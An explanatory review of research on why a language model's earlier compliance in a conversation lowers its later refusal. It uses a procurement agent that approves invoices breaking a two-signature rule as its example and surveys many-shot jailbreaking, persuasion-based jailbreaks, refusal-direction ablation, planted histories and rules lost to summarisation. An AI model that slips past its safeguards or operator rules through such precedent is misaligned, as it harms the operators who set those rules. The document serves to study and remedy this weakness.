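# Why Earlier Compliance Lowers a Language Model's Later Refusal: Competing Explanations, Tests and Remedies

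## What the effect is and how it might be explained

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Developers train the models behind chat assistants and software agents to refuse some requests, either because they are harmful or because they break the operator's rules. A model that has complied with questionable requests earlier in a conversation or automated task is often less likely to refuse the next one. There are four competing explanations for this effect, and anyone trying to fix it needs to know which one applies, because a remedy for one cause may do nothing for another.

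Suppose a company uses a language model as a procurement agent to process its invoices. The agent's instructions include the company's policy that every invoice needs two signatures. This morning the agent approved three small invoices with only one signature each. Now an employee asks it to approve a large invoice that also has only one signature.

The setting is plausible. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested twelve models as a purchasing chatbot in a simulated workplace. The chatbot's instructions included an environmental rule, and certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others. Depending on the model, the chatbot followed the rule in 43.5% to 89.5% of trials, pooled over several wordings of the rule and several levels of fine. These were first requests, so no earlier breach could explain the violations. When a user asked a chatbot that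 had picked a forbidden supplier to double-check, it often corrected itself, so one breach does not determine later behavior.

The effect is therefore a difference between two probabilities of refusal for the same request, word for word:

P(refusal | request alone) − P(refusal | request after earlier compliance)

The effect is the difference between how often a model complies after earlier compliance and how often it complies with the same request cold, meaning with no earlier turns. An agent that approves a large invoice after three breaches shows no effect if it would have approved the invoice cold. Models also differ greatly in how they behave after earlier unsafe actions. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested seventeen models with three unsafe actions already in the log. Some never chose another unsafe action, while one did in 76 out of 100 scenarios.

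Much of the research measures the effect in log-odds rather than percentages, because a small change in percentage points can hide a large influence. The log-odds of an outcome are the logarithm of its probability p divided by the probability of its opposite, ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose the agent would approve the large invoice 20% of the time if it came first, and 50% of the time after the three small ones. The odds rise from 1 to 4 to even, and the log-odds rise from ln 0.25, or −1.39, to 0, an increase of 1.39. The same increase would take a stricter agent, one that approves such an invoice 2% of the time, only to about 7.5%.

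Log-odds have a second attraction, which is that independent pieces of evidence add. Bayes' rule in this form reads:

log-odds after the evidence = log-odds before it + log of the likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a model of this kind to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, as it read growing numbers of example exchanges. The predictions correlated at 0.98 with Llama's answer probabilities on held-out data. Each example counted for less than the one before, so on this account the first small invoice should affect the agent more than the third. However, the main tasks were yes/no questions about personality, so applying the arithmetic to refusals is an extrapolation.

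### What the model reads

Before a chat model receives a conversation, software writes it as one string of tokens (words and pieces of words), with special markers to show where each turn begins and whose it is. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual template: a marker that opens the user's turn, the instruction, a marker that closes the turn, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues the string from there. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from the AI company Anthropic, therefore describes a reply as the completion of the Assistant's turn in a dialogue. For an agent, the string also includes the system prompt, which gives the operator's standing instructions, and the results of tools, such as the text of a scanned invoice. The whole string is called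 the transcript.

The procurement agent's weights, the numbers set by training, have not changed during the morning. Its only record of the three approvals is the text in its context, which it reads again each time it produces something new. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, point out that every entry in this record has the same token form, and that only the role header shows which entries are the model's own. An experimenter can therefore create a planted history by writing the three approvals by hand and placing them in the assistant's turns.

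The role header may still make a difference. Li and colleagues placed identical text in an assistant, a user or a system message and compared the internal states of 25 open models. In 13 of them, the internal states for the assistant version differed distinctly from those for the other two. Seven of those 13, and none of the other 12, could also recognise the message as their own when asked who wrote it. So some models have an internal marker of authorship and others, as far as these measures show, do not. This bears directly on any explanation that appeals to the agent's own past acts.

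### Where refusal comes from

Prediction of ordinary text gives a model no settled habit of refusing. Developers add the habit afterwards, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning they supply example replies, including refusals of harmful requests, and adjust the weights to make each example more probable, token by token. The quantity that training reduces is

loss = − Σ log p(next token of the example | request, example so far)

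In preference optimisation they supply pairs of replies to one request and mark one as better. Direct preference optimisation, a common version, uses

loss = − log σ( β [ log p(r|x)/p₀(r|x) − log p(h|x)/p₀(h|x) ] )

Here x is a harmful request, r is a refusal, h is a harmful reply, and p₀ is the model before this training. β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the harmful reply.

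*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used 2.1 million examples for fine-tuning and then 150,000 preference pairs, following the procedure of *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model family. One safety collection supplied 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs. Most of the rest was chat, mathematics, logic puzzles and similar material, so the training that teaches refusal also teaches a great deal of compliance.

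Both stages of training tend to work on the opening of a reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons. People who write example replies do not naturally start helping with something harmful and then refuse halfway. And when training scores the model's own replies, a model that has learnt to open with a refusal almost never produces a bad opening, so training almost never penalises what it would write after one.

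Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason why safety training tends to concentrate on early tokens. After the first words of a refusal, even a model without safety training can predict the rest with some confidence. If it already gives one token a probability above 1 − ε, the derivative of its output probabilities has a squared size below 2ε, leaving hardly any signal to change the weights. This near-certainty is an idealisation. In two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose steeply after the first few positions, for both refusals and harmful replies, but stayed far below 1. The argument does not show that later tokens go untrained.

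### The refusal direction

Refusal also corresponds to activity inside the network that researchers can measure and alter. As a model reads, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues recorded the activations at the template tokens just after the instruction, averaged them over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other. This gave them a candidate direction for each layer and token position, and they kept the one that worked best on separate validation prompts.

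Arditi and colleagues then intervened in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. Adding the direction to the activations (steering) made the models refuse harmless requests, including one about the health benefits of yoga. Removing it from every layer and position (ablation) made them answer harmful requests of a kind they almost always refused otherwise. They concluded that a single direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

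*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) qualifies that conclusion. It computed directions for 11 sets of refusals and found them geometrically distinct, with safety refusals closer to one another than to refusals from lack of ability or lack of detail in the request. Steering along any of them still produced much the same trade-off between refusing and refusing too much. The refusal direction therefore remains a good instrument, but it depends on the examples used to compute it. A direction computed from plainly harmful instructions may register little when a procurement agent declines an invoice because a signature is missing, so a tester should check that it responds to such refusals before interpreting its strength.

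### Three cases under one name

"The model had already complied" can describe three different situations. In harmless earlier compliance, the agent has passed three invoices that carried both signatures. In harmful earlier compliance, it has passed three invoices that it should have sent back. In compliance already begun within the same reply, the agent has started its answer about the large invoice with "Approved" and may or may not continue complying.

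In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) independently varied the number of harmless and harmful demonstrations of compliance before asking a harmful question. A demonstration is a request and reply in the transcript from which a model may pick up a pattern. In three of four models, compliance with the harmful question rose as the share of harmful demonstrations increased; in the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, it hardly changed. Harmless demonstrations had no detectable effect on harmful compliance in OLMo-3.1-32B and raised it very slightly in GPT-OSS-20B. They lowered it in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B, so a history of legitimate work might even make some agents less likely to comply with a harmful request.

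The training stage mattered too. When Dai and Patel tested OLMo-3.1-32B after supervised fine-tuning, harmless demonstrations did raise harmful compliance, but after preference optimisation they no longer did. This result comes from one model family, but it is a reason not to treat ordinary helpfulness earlier in a transcript as either safe or dangerous in general.

Compliance within a reply differs from compliance in earlier turns because the model has not just started a new turn. When the employee submits the large invoice, the software adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the agent starts a new reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal assessment of harm is far easier to read at these assistant-header tokens than at the tokens of a reply in progress, even when the header was inserted deep into a harmful reply. A new turn thus gives the model an opportunity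 to refuse that it lacks mid-sentence. Many results come from replies that someone has started on the model's behalf, and we can't assume that they also apply to compliance in earlier turns.

### Four explanations

According to the learned-rule explanation, the three small invoices act as demonstrations. The agent learns from them that invoices with one signature are approved, and it applies that pattern to the large invoice. This is in-context learning, a change in behaviour that comes from the transcript, with no change to the weights. If this explanation is right, it should matter little who approved the earlier invoices.

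According to the persona explanation, the agent infers what sort of character it is playing. Three waived signatures are evidence that the character is a clerk who does not bother with controls, and such a clerk would approve the large invoice too. The same clerk would probably also be lax about spending limits, even though no invoice in the transcript has involved them.

A third possibility is consistency pressure, where the agent approves the large invoice because it made the earlier approvals itself and refusing now would be inconsistent with them. If so, the same three approvals should influence it less when they appear under another agent's name.

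Refusal may be shallow, meaning that safety training affects mainly the first few tokens of a reply. If so, little in the agent's training would lead it to refuse once it has written "Approved", and three earlier replies that open with an approval make it more likely to open the fourth the same way.

Each of these explanations has some evidence behind it, though often from studies of related behaviours. Two experiments bear on consistency pressure, but neither concerned refusal. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) planted a yes or a no in the model's own turn and found, in 22 open models, that it shifted the log-odds of the answer to a different question about the same thing. The experiment did not vary whose answer it was, so the shift could also come from the model picking up a pattern in the transcript. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) did vary this, using moral questions,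 and found that models adopted identical content far more often when it was presented as their own earlier judgement than as someone else's suggestion, though the gap was smaller in the newest model.

The four explanations can all be true together, because they don't all explain the same thing. The learned rule and the persona concern what the model infers from the transcript. Shallow refusal, like any account based on the refusal direction, concerns how the network turns what it has inferred into words. Consistency pressure falls between these two groups. It explains why the model's own acts should carry extra weight, but not what in the network applies that weight. Bigelow and colleagues combine inference and intervention on activations in one sum, where steering shifts the model's starting log-odds and examples add evidence.

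A reply that begins by complying tends to continue complying. This is the standard evidence for shallow refusal, but Marks and colleagues explain it in terms of persona. In their reading, the network infers from the compliant opening that the Assistant is most likely complying, and writes the rest to match.

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, show how the levels can connect. They steered Llama-3.1-8B towards a compliant persona, and its refusals on 313 forbidden prompts fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. Removing the persona direction at one late layer brought refusals back to 96.8%, while removing a random direction there left them at 1.6%. More than half of the steered replies were incoherent rather than compliant, and steering activations directly is a cruder intervention than putting three invoices in a log. Still, the result makes a combined explanation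 credible for the procurement agent. The agent infers from the morning's approvals that it is playing a lax clerk, this inference keeps the refusal signal from reaching the output, and the reply opens with "Approved".

Evidence for one explanation counts against another only where the two predict different behaviour. For example, if the log attributes the three small invoices to a different agent, a learned rule should still make the model less likely to refuse, but consistency pressure should not.

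## Showing that earlier compliance is the cause

Suppose the procurement agent approves the large invoice more often after approving the three small ones than when it sees only the large one. The earlier approvals may be the cause, but the two transcripts also differ in other ways. The longer one contains more text, already mentions invoices with one signature, and puts more distance between the two-signature rule and the agent's next reply. Any of these differences could make refusal less likely. If together they account for the whole drop in refusals, the earlier approvals had no effect to explain.

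A tester can find out by building the transcript up in steps and ending every version with the same large invoice.

### Five versions of the transcript

The baseline is the cold version, in which the agent sees the system prompt with the rule and then the large invoice. The agent has to approve this request sometimes and refuse it sometimes, or its approval rate will have no room to rise or no room to fall. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) had this problem in 22 of their 49 comparisons when they tried persuasive prompts on GPT-4o in *Call Me A Jerk*. The model always complied even without persuasion in 12 comparisons and never complied at all in 10. For their main study in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) first tested every candidate request and then chose from those with middling compliance rates.

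Some requests selected in this way land in the middle range by luck, so the tester has to measure the cold rate again after selection. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, selected requests that a model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Compliance was 42.3% during selection and 23.1% on a fresh cold run. A tester who used the first figure as the baseline would have seen a 19-point drop in compliance that no earlier turn had caused.

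The next condition uses unrelated filler of equal length, such as three exchanges about meeting-room bookings. If approvals of the large invoice rise as much after the bookings as after the small invoices, then length, or the presence of earlier turns, is enough to explain the effect. However, filler may not be neutral. Jordan had models refuse an extreme request on a different topic before they received the test request. Compliance with the test request then fell by 11.8 to 30.5 percentage points on five of nine models and rose by 16.8 and 10.7 points on two others. Jordan notes that separating the effect of the refusal from the effect of changing the subject would require an unrelated harmless question, which the study did not include. As a precaution, the agent's filler should contain no refusals. A tester who also wants to exclude every kind of compliance can use documents that contain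 no requests.

In the third version, the user's message lists the three small invoices, with the supplier, amount and single signature for each, and then asks about the large one. The agent does nothing with the small invoices. This rules out the subject matter as the cause. The tester has to decide whether the message should also say that a colleague approved the small invoices. If it does, the agent can already pick up a pattern from those approvals, and part of the effect of any learned rule will appear in this version. Leaving out the approvals means that their effects are tested only in the next version.

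In that step, the tester plants compliance by keeping the same three invoices and writing approvals into the assistant's turns. If the tester has matched length and topic, any further rise comes from the approvals.

Finally, the agent can process the small invoices itself and write its own replies. This guards against a result that depends on something odd in the planted text, such as a tone the agent would never use. That is a concern because some models detect planted histories. This version is also the closest to a real session. But the tester no longer controls whether any earlier compliance occurs, because that now depends on the agent.

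### Keeping only the sessions where the agent complied

When the agent writes its own replies, it sometimes refuses the small invoices. Discarding those sessions and comparing the rest with the cold version biases the result, because whatever made the agent approve the small invoices may also make it approve the large one.

The bias can be large. Take an invented agent on which earlier approvals have no effect whatsoever. It deals equally often with a familiar supplier and an unfamiliar one, and it approves 80% of single-signature invoices from the first and 10% from the second, regardless of what came before. Its cold approval rate is therefore 45%. Each session concerns one supplier, and the tester keeps only the sessions in which the agent approved the first invoice. Eight in nine of these involve the familiar supplier, so the approval rate for the next invoice is

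(0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.1²) / 0.45 ≈ 72%

Approval seems to have risen from 45% to 72%, but earlier compliance did not contribute to the rise. The cause could be the wording of the request, the user's tone or an unannounced update to the model.

In one condition of Jordan's experiment, Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, received a large request that Jordan had written to be refused, followed by a smaller version of it. Opus 5 refused the large request outright in only 57.5% of trials. After an outright refusal, it complied with the smaller request 42.3% of the time. In the remaining trials, it complied 97.0% to 98.3% of the time. This gap of about 55 points does not by itself show that giving way once leads to giving way again, because the model's own responses determined which group each trial fell into, and some of its partial answers to the large request had already delivered much of what the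 smaller one asked for.

Jordan's main results therefore keep every conversation and group it by the opening that the experiment assigned to it, whatever the model then did. For the procurement agent, the corresponding quantity is

P(approves large invoice | session opens with the small ones) − P(approves large invoice | cold)

This comparison is fair, but it measures the effect of asking the agent about the small invoices, not of the agent approving them. The average includes sessions in which the agent refused them, which usually dilutes the effect. Dividing the difference by the share of sessions in which the agent approved would correct this only if the small invoices influenced the later decision solely through the approvals. They can also influence it through the session's length and topic.

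A better solution is to have the agent write its approvals once and to put the same saved text before every large invoice in the test. The approvals are then the agent's own words, but they no longer depend on which large invoice follows. Meincke and colleagues did something similar in their 2025 pilot for two techniques that needed an earlier exchange. They sampled the model's first reply once and reused it in all further conversations.

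Scoring can reintroduce the same bias. In part of Jordan's study, the two models that judged the replies disagreed on 18.3% of cold conversations and 11.1% of those with earlier turns. Dropping the disputed replies would have removed a larger share of the cold conversations, so Jordan kept those replies and counted them as non-compliant.

### From 47% to 83%

Meincke and colleagues tested whether seven techniques for persuading people also work on language models. One of them, commitment, relies on people being more likely to agree to a request after they have agreed to a smaller, related one. In May 2026 the group published results for Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, three reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they reply. Every conversation ended with a request for help in making one of six regulated substances. Each technique had one prompt that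 used it and one that didn't, and the group ran each combination of model, substance and prompt 500 times, or 126,000 conversations in total.

Across all seven techniques, compliance was 35.3% without persuasion and 51.3% with it. Commitment made the largest difference, raising compliance from 47% to 83%. That is an increase of 1.71 in log-odds, compared with 0.66 for all seven techniques together. Dolan (2026) reports in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* that these figures count compliance "in some capacity", so an answer that withheld the exact quantities or temperatures still counted.

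The pilot had found a larger effect in an older and smaller model, GPT-4o mini. After complying with a milder request of the same kind, the model insulted the user in 100% of conversations, up from 18.8%. Its compliance with requests about a restricted drug rose from 0.7% to 100%.

These effects are large, and because prompts were randomly assigned, something in the commitment prompt caused them. It is harder to tell which part did, because the prompt added an extra turn, related content and the model's own compliance all at once. The control was the bare request. In the commitment version, the user first asked for something similar but easier, the transcript showed the model complying in full, and then the user made the test request. In terms of the procurement agent, the experiment compares the cold version with compliance on the small invoices, but omits both the filler and the user's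 list.

Other results in the same study suggest what the missing steps might have shown. The control prompts for the seven techniques made the same six requests without deliberate persuasion, yet compliance ranged from 19% to 57%. Evidently, the text around a request can greatly affect compliance even when the model hasn't complied with an earlier request.

The prompts for reciprocity, the tendency to return a favour, are close to the version in which the user supplies the information. In these prompts, the user provided instructions for a related substance and then made the test request. The models complied 24% of the time when the user claimed to have photographed the instructions and 31% when the user claimed to have written them out by hand, compared with 47% for the bare request. Related content from the user did not raise compliance in these prompts, which makes it less likely that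 related content alone explains the 83%. The comparison is rough because Meincke and colleagues did not design the prompts for it, and the offer of a favour may itself have made the models more likely to refuse. The models' written reasoning sometimes identified a persuasion attempt.

Meincke and colleagues say they don't know exactly why persuasion works. Their most plausible explanation is that models have picked up the habit of following through on commitments from human text, which would be a form of consistency pressure. The 83% fits that explanation, but it fits a learned rule or an inferred persona equally well.

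### When an earlier answer increases refusal

Jordan's study found an effect in the opposite direction. It tested nine production models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 60 questions. Each question asked for one negative opinion about a class of real institutions, such as which advertising agency is the most complacent. In one condition, the model first answered a neutral factual question about the same class, such as what services advertising agencies offer.

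That one harmless answer lowered compliance with the opinion question on all nine models, by 3.7 to 34.5 percentage points. The pooled estimate was a drop of 17.8 points. Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance fell from 29.8% to 0.3%. The drop was statistically significant on seven models. The other two started at only 3.7% and 6.5%, so their rates could not fall much.

Jordan's neutral factual question and the commitment prompt of Meincke and colleagues both add a turn, related content and the model's own compliance. Both studies also used the same fixed version of GPT-5 mini, yet their results went in opposite directions. After Jordan's question, the model's compliance fell from 46.0% to 11.5%. Under the commitment prompt, the share of its replies that were not refusals rose from 32.7% to 65.8%. Neither the three shared additions nor the choice of model can by itself explain the difference.

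Both results can hold because the earlier request was related to the later one in different ways. Meincke and colleagues had the model first comply with a milder request of the same kind, which is a precedent for complying again. A factual answer about advertising agencies is no precedent for passing judgement on them, and may even be a precedent for sticking to facts. Jordan had the 60 cold refusals classified, and 53 were based on a lack of knowledge, meaning the model would have been guessing. Exchanging facts just beforehand could plausibly make a guess seem more out of place, though Jordan did not test this.

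The effect also depends on the kind of final request. Jordan tested six of the models on requests from public benchmarks that each model had sometimes refused. Most of the refused benchmark requests asked for something usable, such as code or instructions, whereas the opinion questions asked only for a judgement. On the benchmark requests, a harmless first question either made no difference or raised compliance slightly. The drop of 17.8 points is therefore specific to the opinion questions and not a general consequence of having answered something.

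Scoring also differed. Jordan counted a reply as compliant only if both judges did, and counted partial answers as failures to comply, so the sizes of the two effects are not directly comparable. An experiment would have to pair each kind of earlier request with each kind of test request to find out which difference reverses the sign of the effect.

A tester who wants to know how this morning's approvals affected the procurement agent therefore has to reproduce approvals of three invoices that broke the rule, not three correctly signed ones. The tester also has to keep the cold baseline in the comparison. If Jordan had used the conversations with a neutral question as the baseline, every other history would have looked 17.8 points more persuasive on average, and the conclusion about the refused large request would have changed for five of the nine models.

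### Sheer length

A long transcript might weaken refusal regardless of its content. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested this by filling the context of Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 128,000 tokens before asking one of 50 clearly harmful questions. The filler was harmful questions and answers, harmless ones, a single repeated exchange, ordinary prose or meaningless text.

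Context length mattered more than the number of examples. Contexts of the same length produced similar patterns whether they held 128 examples or 2,048. In the Llama models, harmless examples weakened refusal at least as much as harmful ones, and dummy text, which contained no compliance, was often as effective as either. If the procurement agent behaved like these models, the three approvals might matter only because they lengthen the context.

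The result is limited, however, because most of the experiments opened with an instruction that gave the model a secret role, which pushes towards compliance by itself. When the opening instruction was harmless, the models largely kept refusing until the context was nearly full. Refusal also weakened unevenly as the context grew. With questions and answers as filler, it was weak at around 512 to 1,024 tokens, recovered, and weakened again near the maximum. With prose, the first weak stretch came later in most models, at roughly 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

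This last detail affects the choice of filler. Three short invoice exchanges could easily total 500 to 1,000 tokens, and a block of prose of the same length might miss a weak stretch that the exchanges hit. The filler should therefore match the exchanges in the number and format of turns as well as in length.

Newer experiments have found cases in which length alone had little or no effect. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave agents about 10,000 tokens of extra tool descriptions and compared this with neutral padding of similar length. The tool descriptions made the agents break more rules. Length alone accounted for 38% of that increase in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it in Llama 3.3 70B. Whether length is a serious rival explanation therefore depends on the model, and the filler version of the test measures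 how much length contributes.

### Losing the rule

The procurement agent refuses single-signature invoices only because it has been given a rule. If the rule loses influence or drops out of the context during the session, the agent will refuse less often, and this change will follow a series of approvals only because both come late in the session.

In Gamage's main experiment, agents worked through a simulated debugging session and, at the second turn, read a file with eight formatting rules. Three rules required something in every reply, such as an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 but 33% at turn 16, while it included the incident number in 100% of its replies over the same period. Gamage's explanation is that the file receives less of the model's attention as later text accumulates,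 and that this reduces compliance with prohibitions more because the model has to suppress a habit at every turn.

The finding is narrower than the paper's title suggests. In the same model, compliance with the bans on headers, the first person and the word "however" never dropped below 87%, so most of the decay came from the rules on bullet points and, later, code blocks. Gemma 4 31B obeyed nearly every rule to the end. All eight rules also concerned formatting, and no agent had to refuse a request.

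A more basic problem with using this result as a rival explanation is that the agents' earlier replies stayed in the transcript. A list of bullet points at turn 10 was still visible at turn 16, where it could serve as an example. Gamage acknowledges that this may have inflated the decay, so the apparent fading of the rule could partly be the effect that the tester is trying to isolate. A tester could separate the effect of distance from that of the earlier violations by replacing those violations with replies of the same length that obey the rule. Distance is to blame if the agent still breaks the rule as often at turn 16, whereas a return to obeying the rule means that the earlier violations were the cause.

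A rule can also disappear from the transcript altogether, because the software around many agents replaces older turns with a summary when the transcript gets too long. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models nine tasks in which a rule, such as a ban on purchases above $100, forbade a later request. With the full transcript in view, no model broke a rule. After one round of summarising, the models broke the rule in 30% of episodes. When they had never received the rule, they did what it forbade in 47% of episodes.

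Chen then checked what the summaries contained. There were no violations in the 90 episodes where the summary kept the rule, but there were violations in 38% of the 315 episodes where the summary dropped it. This is only a correlation, but Chen also intervened directly with one model, GLM-5.1. It never broke the rule in an unsummarised transcript of 5,900 tokens, which counts against length as the cause. It broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary without the rule, and never when the rule was put back into the same summary.

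This is strong evidence, and it concerns the kind of rule the procurement agent has. Violations rose by 50 points for company policies, which a model has no reason to follow unless told to, but by only 6 points for safety norms that training had already instilled. Violations of the purchase limit rose by 43 points. A lost rule is therefore a much less likely explanation when a model gives in to a plainly harmful request than when a procurement agent exceeds its limit.

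Where the rule is stored also matters. In a separate test, Chen found no rise in violations when the rule was in a system message that the software preserved, compared with rises of 33 to 50 points when it was in a user's instruction, a memory entry or a tool result. With such software, the two-signature rule would be safe in the agent's system prompt but not in a policy document that the agent opened at nine o'clock.

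Before running any experiment, a tester can check whether the rule was missing by reading the exact text the agent received when it approved the large invoice. The full session log isn't enough, because it may still contain a rule that the summary left out. A summary could easily record that the agent approved three invoices but omit the policy they broke. If the rule is missing, the tester can put it back and run the request again, as Chen did, to measure how much of the drop in refusals was due to its absence.

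Even then, the missing rule may not explain everything. With DeepSeek-V4, violations occurred in 59% of episodes after summarising, compared with 37% when there had never been a rule. Chen suggests that the summary makes the pending task look normal, which would mean the history itself has an influence. But each percentage comes from 27 episodes, so the difference is between 16 violations and 10.

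### A worked example

The following figures for the procurement agent are invented. The rule is visible throughout, and the tester has matched the versions for length and format.

| What comes before the large invoice | Approval rate | Log-odds | Rise at this step | Share of total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (cold) | 20% | −1.39 | | |
| Unrelated filler | 24% | −1.15 | 0.23 | 17% |
| The small invoices, listed by the user | 31% | −0.80 | 0.35 | 25% |
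| The small invoices with planted approvals | 50% | 0.00 | 0.80 | 58% |

Measured in log-odds, about 58% of the rise from 20% to 50% comes from the planted approvals, about 25% from the topic, and about 17% from having any earlier text of that length. A tester who ran only the cold version and the one with planted approvals would wrongly credit earlier compliance with the whole rise. A learned rule, a persona, consistency pressure and shallow refusal are competing explanations for only the part that comes from the approvals.

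Each step's share of the total depends on the scale. In percentage points, the steps are 4, 7 and 19, or 13%, 23% and 63% of the total. Log-odds are the better scale if the steps act like independent pieces of evidence, but they may not. For example, approvals might count for more in a long transcript than in a short one, and then no single set of shares would be correct.

The number of runs matters as well. For two versions with n independent runs each and approval rates p and q, the standard error of the difference in log-odds is approximately

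√( 1 / (n·p(1 − p)) + 1 / (n·q(1 − q)) )

With 100 runs per version, the standard error for the filler step is 0.34, which is larger than the step itself. The approvals step is 0.80, with a standard error of 0.29. So 100 runs would be enough to show that the approvals matter, but not that the filler does.

Repeating runs with the same invoice also improves precision less than this formula implies, because the history affects some invoices more than others. Jordan calculated how precisely different numbers of questions and repetitions would measure the effect of a refused large request on Opus 5. With 60 questions asked once each, the 95% confidence interval extended 12.9 points either side of the estimate, and asking each question ten times narrowed that only to 8.6. With 10 questions asked ten times each, it extended 19.4 points either side. If the effect on the procurement agent varies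 as much between invoices, trying 60 different invoices once each will give a more precise estimate than trying 10 invoices ten times each, and will take fewer runs.

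## Whether the model learns a rule of complying from the transcript

If the learned-rule explanation is right, the procurement agent treated the three planted approvals as evidence that it should comply, and they raised its log-odds of complying by 0.80. Researchers have turned this idea into a formula for how the effect should grow with the number of demonstrations. The formula fits long histories well, but it is hard to reconcile with a large effect after a single earlier turn.

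### From Bayes' rule to an S-shaped curve

Bigelow and colleagues compare the hypothesis c, that the assistant behaves as it does in the demonstrations, with c′, that it does not. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of c after a transcript x are the prior log-odds, which the model brings from training, plus the evidence, log [ p(x|c) / p(x|c′) ]. They assume that a hypothesis loses log-likelihood in proportion to the number of demonstrations that contradict it. If all N demonstrations fit c, then c loses nothing and c′ loses an amount proportional to N. An ideal learner would therefore count every approval equally, so three approvals would provide three times as much evidence as one.

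Language models learn more slowly than that. In earlier studies, the benefit of each further example shrank as a power of the number of examples already read. If the nth example contributes A/n^α, with α between 0 and 1, the first N together contribute approximately

A/1^α + A/2^α + … + A/N^α ≈ A·N^(1−α) / (1 − α)

With γ standing for A/(1 − α) and b for the prior log-odds, the formula becomes

log-odds of c = b + γ·N^(1−α)

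The last step turns log-odds into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)), on the assumption that the model gives the demonstrated kind of answer exactly as often as it believes c. The resulting curve is S-shaped. It stays low while the prior outweighs the evidence, climbs steeply around the point where the two cancel, and then flattens near 100%. The halfway point is the number of demonstrations at which the log-odds reach zero:

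N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

A hypothetical model has prior log-odds of −4 for complying with a certain request, so it complies 1.8% of the time with no demonstrations. If N demonstrations add √N to the log-odds, four add 2, sixteen add 4 and sixty-four add 8. A developer could improve the model either by lowering the prior to −6 or by halving the evidence that each demonstration supplies.

| Demonstrations | Original model | Prior lowered to −6 | Evidence halved |
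|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 12% | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| 16 | 50% | 12% | 12% |
| 36 | 88% | 50% | 27% |
| 64 | 98% | 88% | 50% |

Lowering the prior moves the halfway point from 16 demonstrations to 36, and halving the evidence moves it to 64. A developer who tested only requests with no demonstrations before them would see a large gain from the lower prior and none from the weaker evidence. The two remedies protect equally well at 16 demonstrations, and weakening the evidence protects better in longer transcripts.

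### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five sets of 1,000 yes/no questions, each asking whether the model would make a given statement. The sets covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Every planted answer fitted the personality being tested. Half of the fitting answers were "yes" and half "no", so a model could not match the personality by always answering "yes".

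The group used 25 different numbers of demonstrations, from 0 to 128, and averaged the model's answer probabilities over 100 random sequences at each. They also steered the model towards or away from the personality at 29 strengths. For each model and set of questions, they modelled the resulting 725 averages with four fitted numbers: b, γ, α and the effect of one unit of steering. The correlation with held-out data was 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, which began to match a personality after only a few demonstrations.

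For the 0.98 result, Bigelow and colleagues held out whole steering strengths, a few at a time, and fitted the formula to data that covered every number of demonstrations. The result therefore shows that the formula can fill in a missing steering strength, but not that someone could forecast the effect of a hundred demonstrations from the effect of ten. Averaging over 100 sequences also removes the differences between transcripts, but a tester with one puzzling log has to explain a single transcript.

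More importantly, the questions concerned personality, not refusal, so c could just as well stand for a character as for a rule. The close fit is therefore no reason to prefer the learned rule to the persona explanation. In another task, which did not involve personality, Llama had to learn scrambled labels for the sentiment of financial sentences. The correlation was 0.96, though the model needed many more demonstrations.

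### What safety training changed in 2024

The work that the formula builds on did concern refusal. In 2024 Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, put up to hundreds of harmful questions with compliant answers ahead of a harmful test question. On Claude 2.0, five demonstrations had no effect on the tasks they tried, while 256 worked consistently. For n demonstrations, the average results followed

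−log P(harmful reply) = C·n^(−α) + K

Performance on unrelated tasks, such as logic and trivia questions, improved along curves of the same form. Anil and colleagues took this as some evidence that the harmful case is ordinary in-context learning. If so, it will be hard to prevent without damaging a model's ability to learn from legitimate examples.

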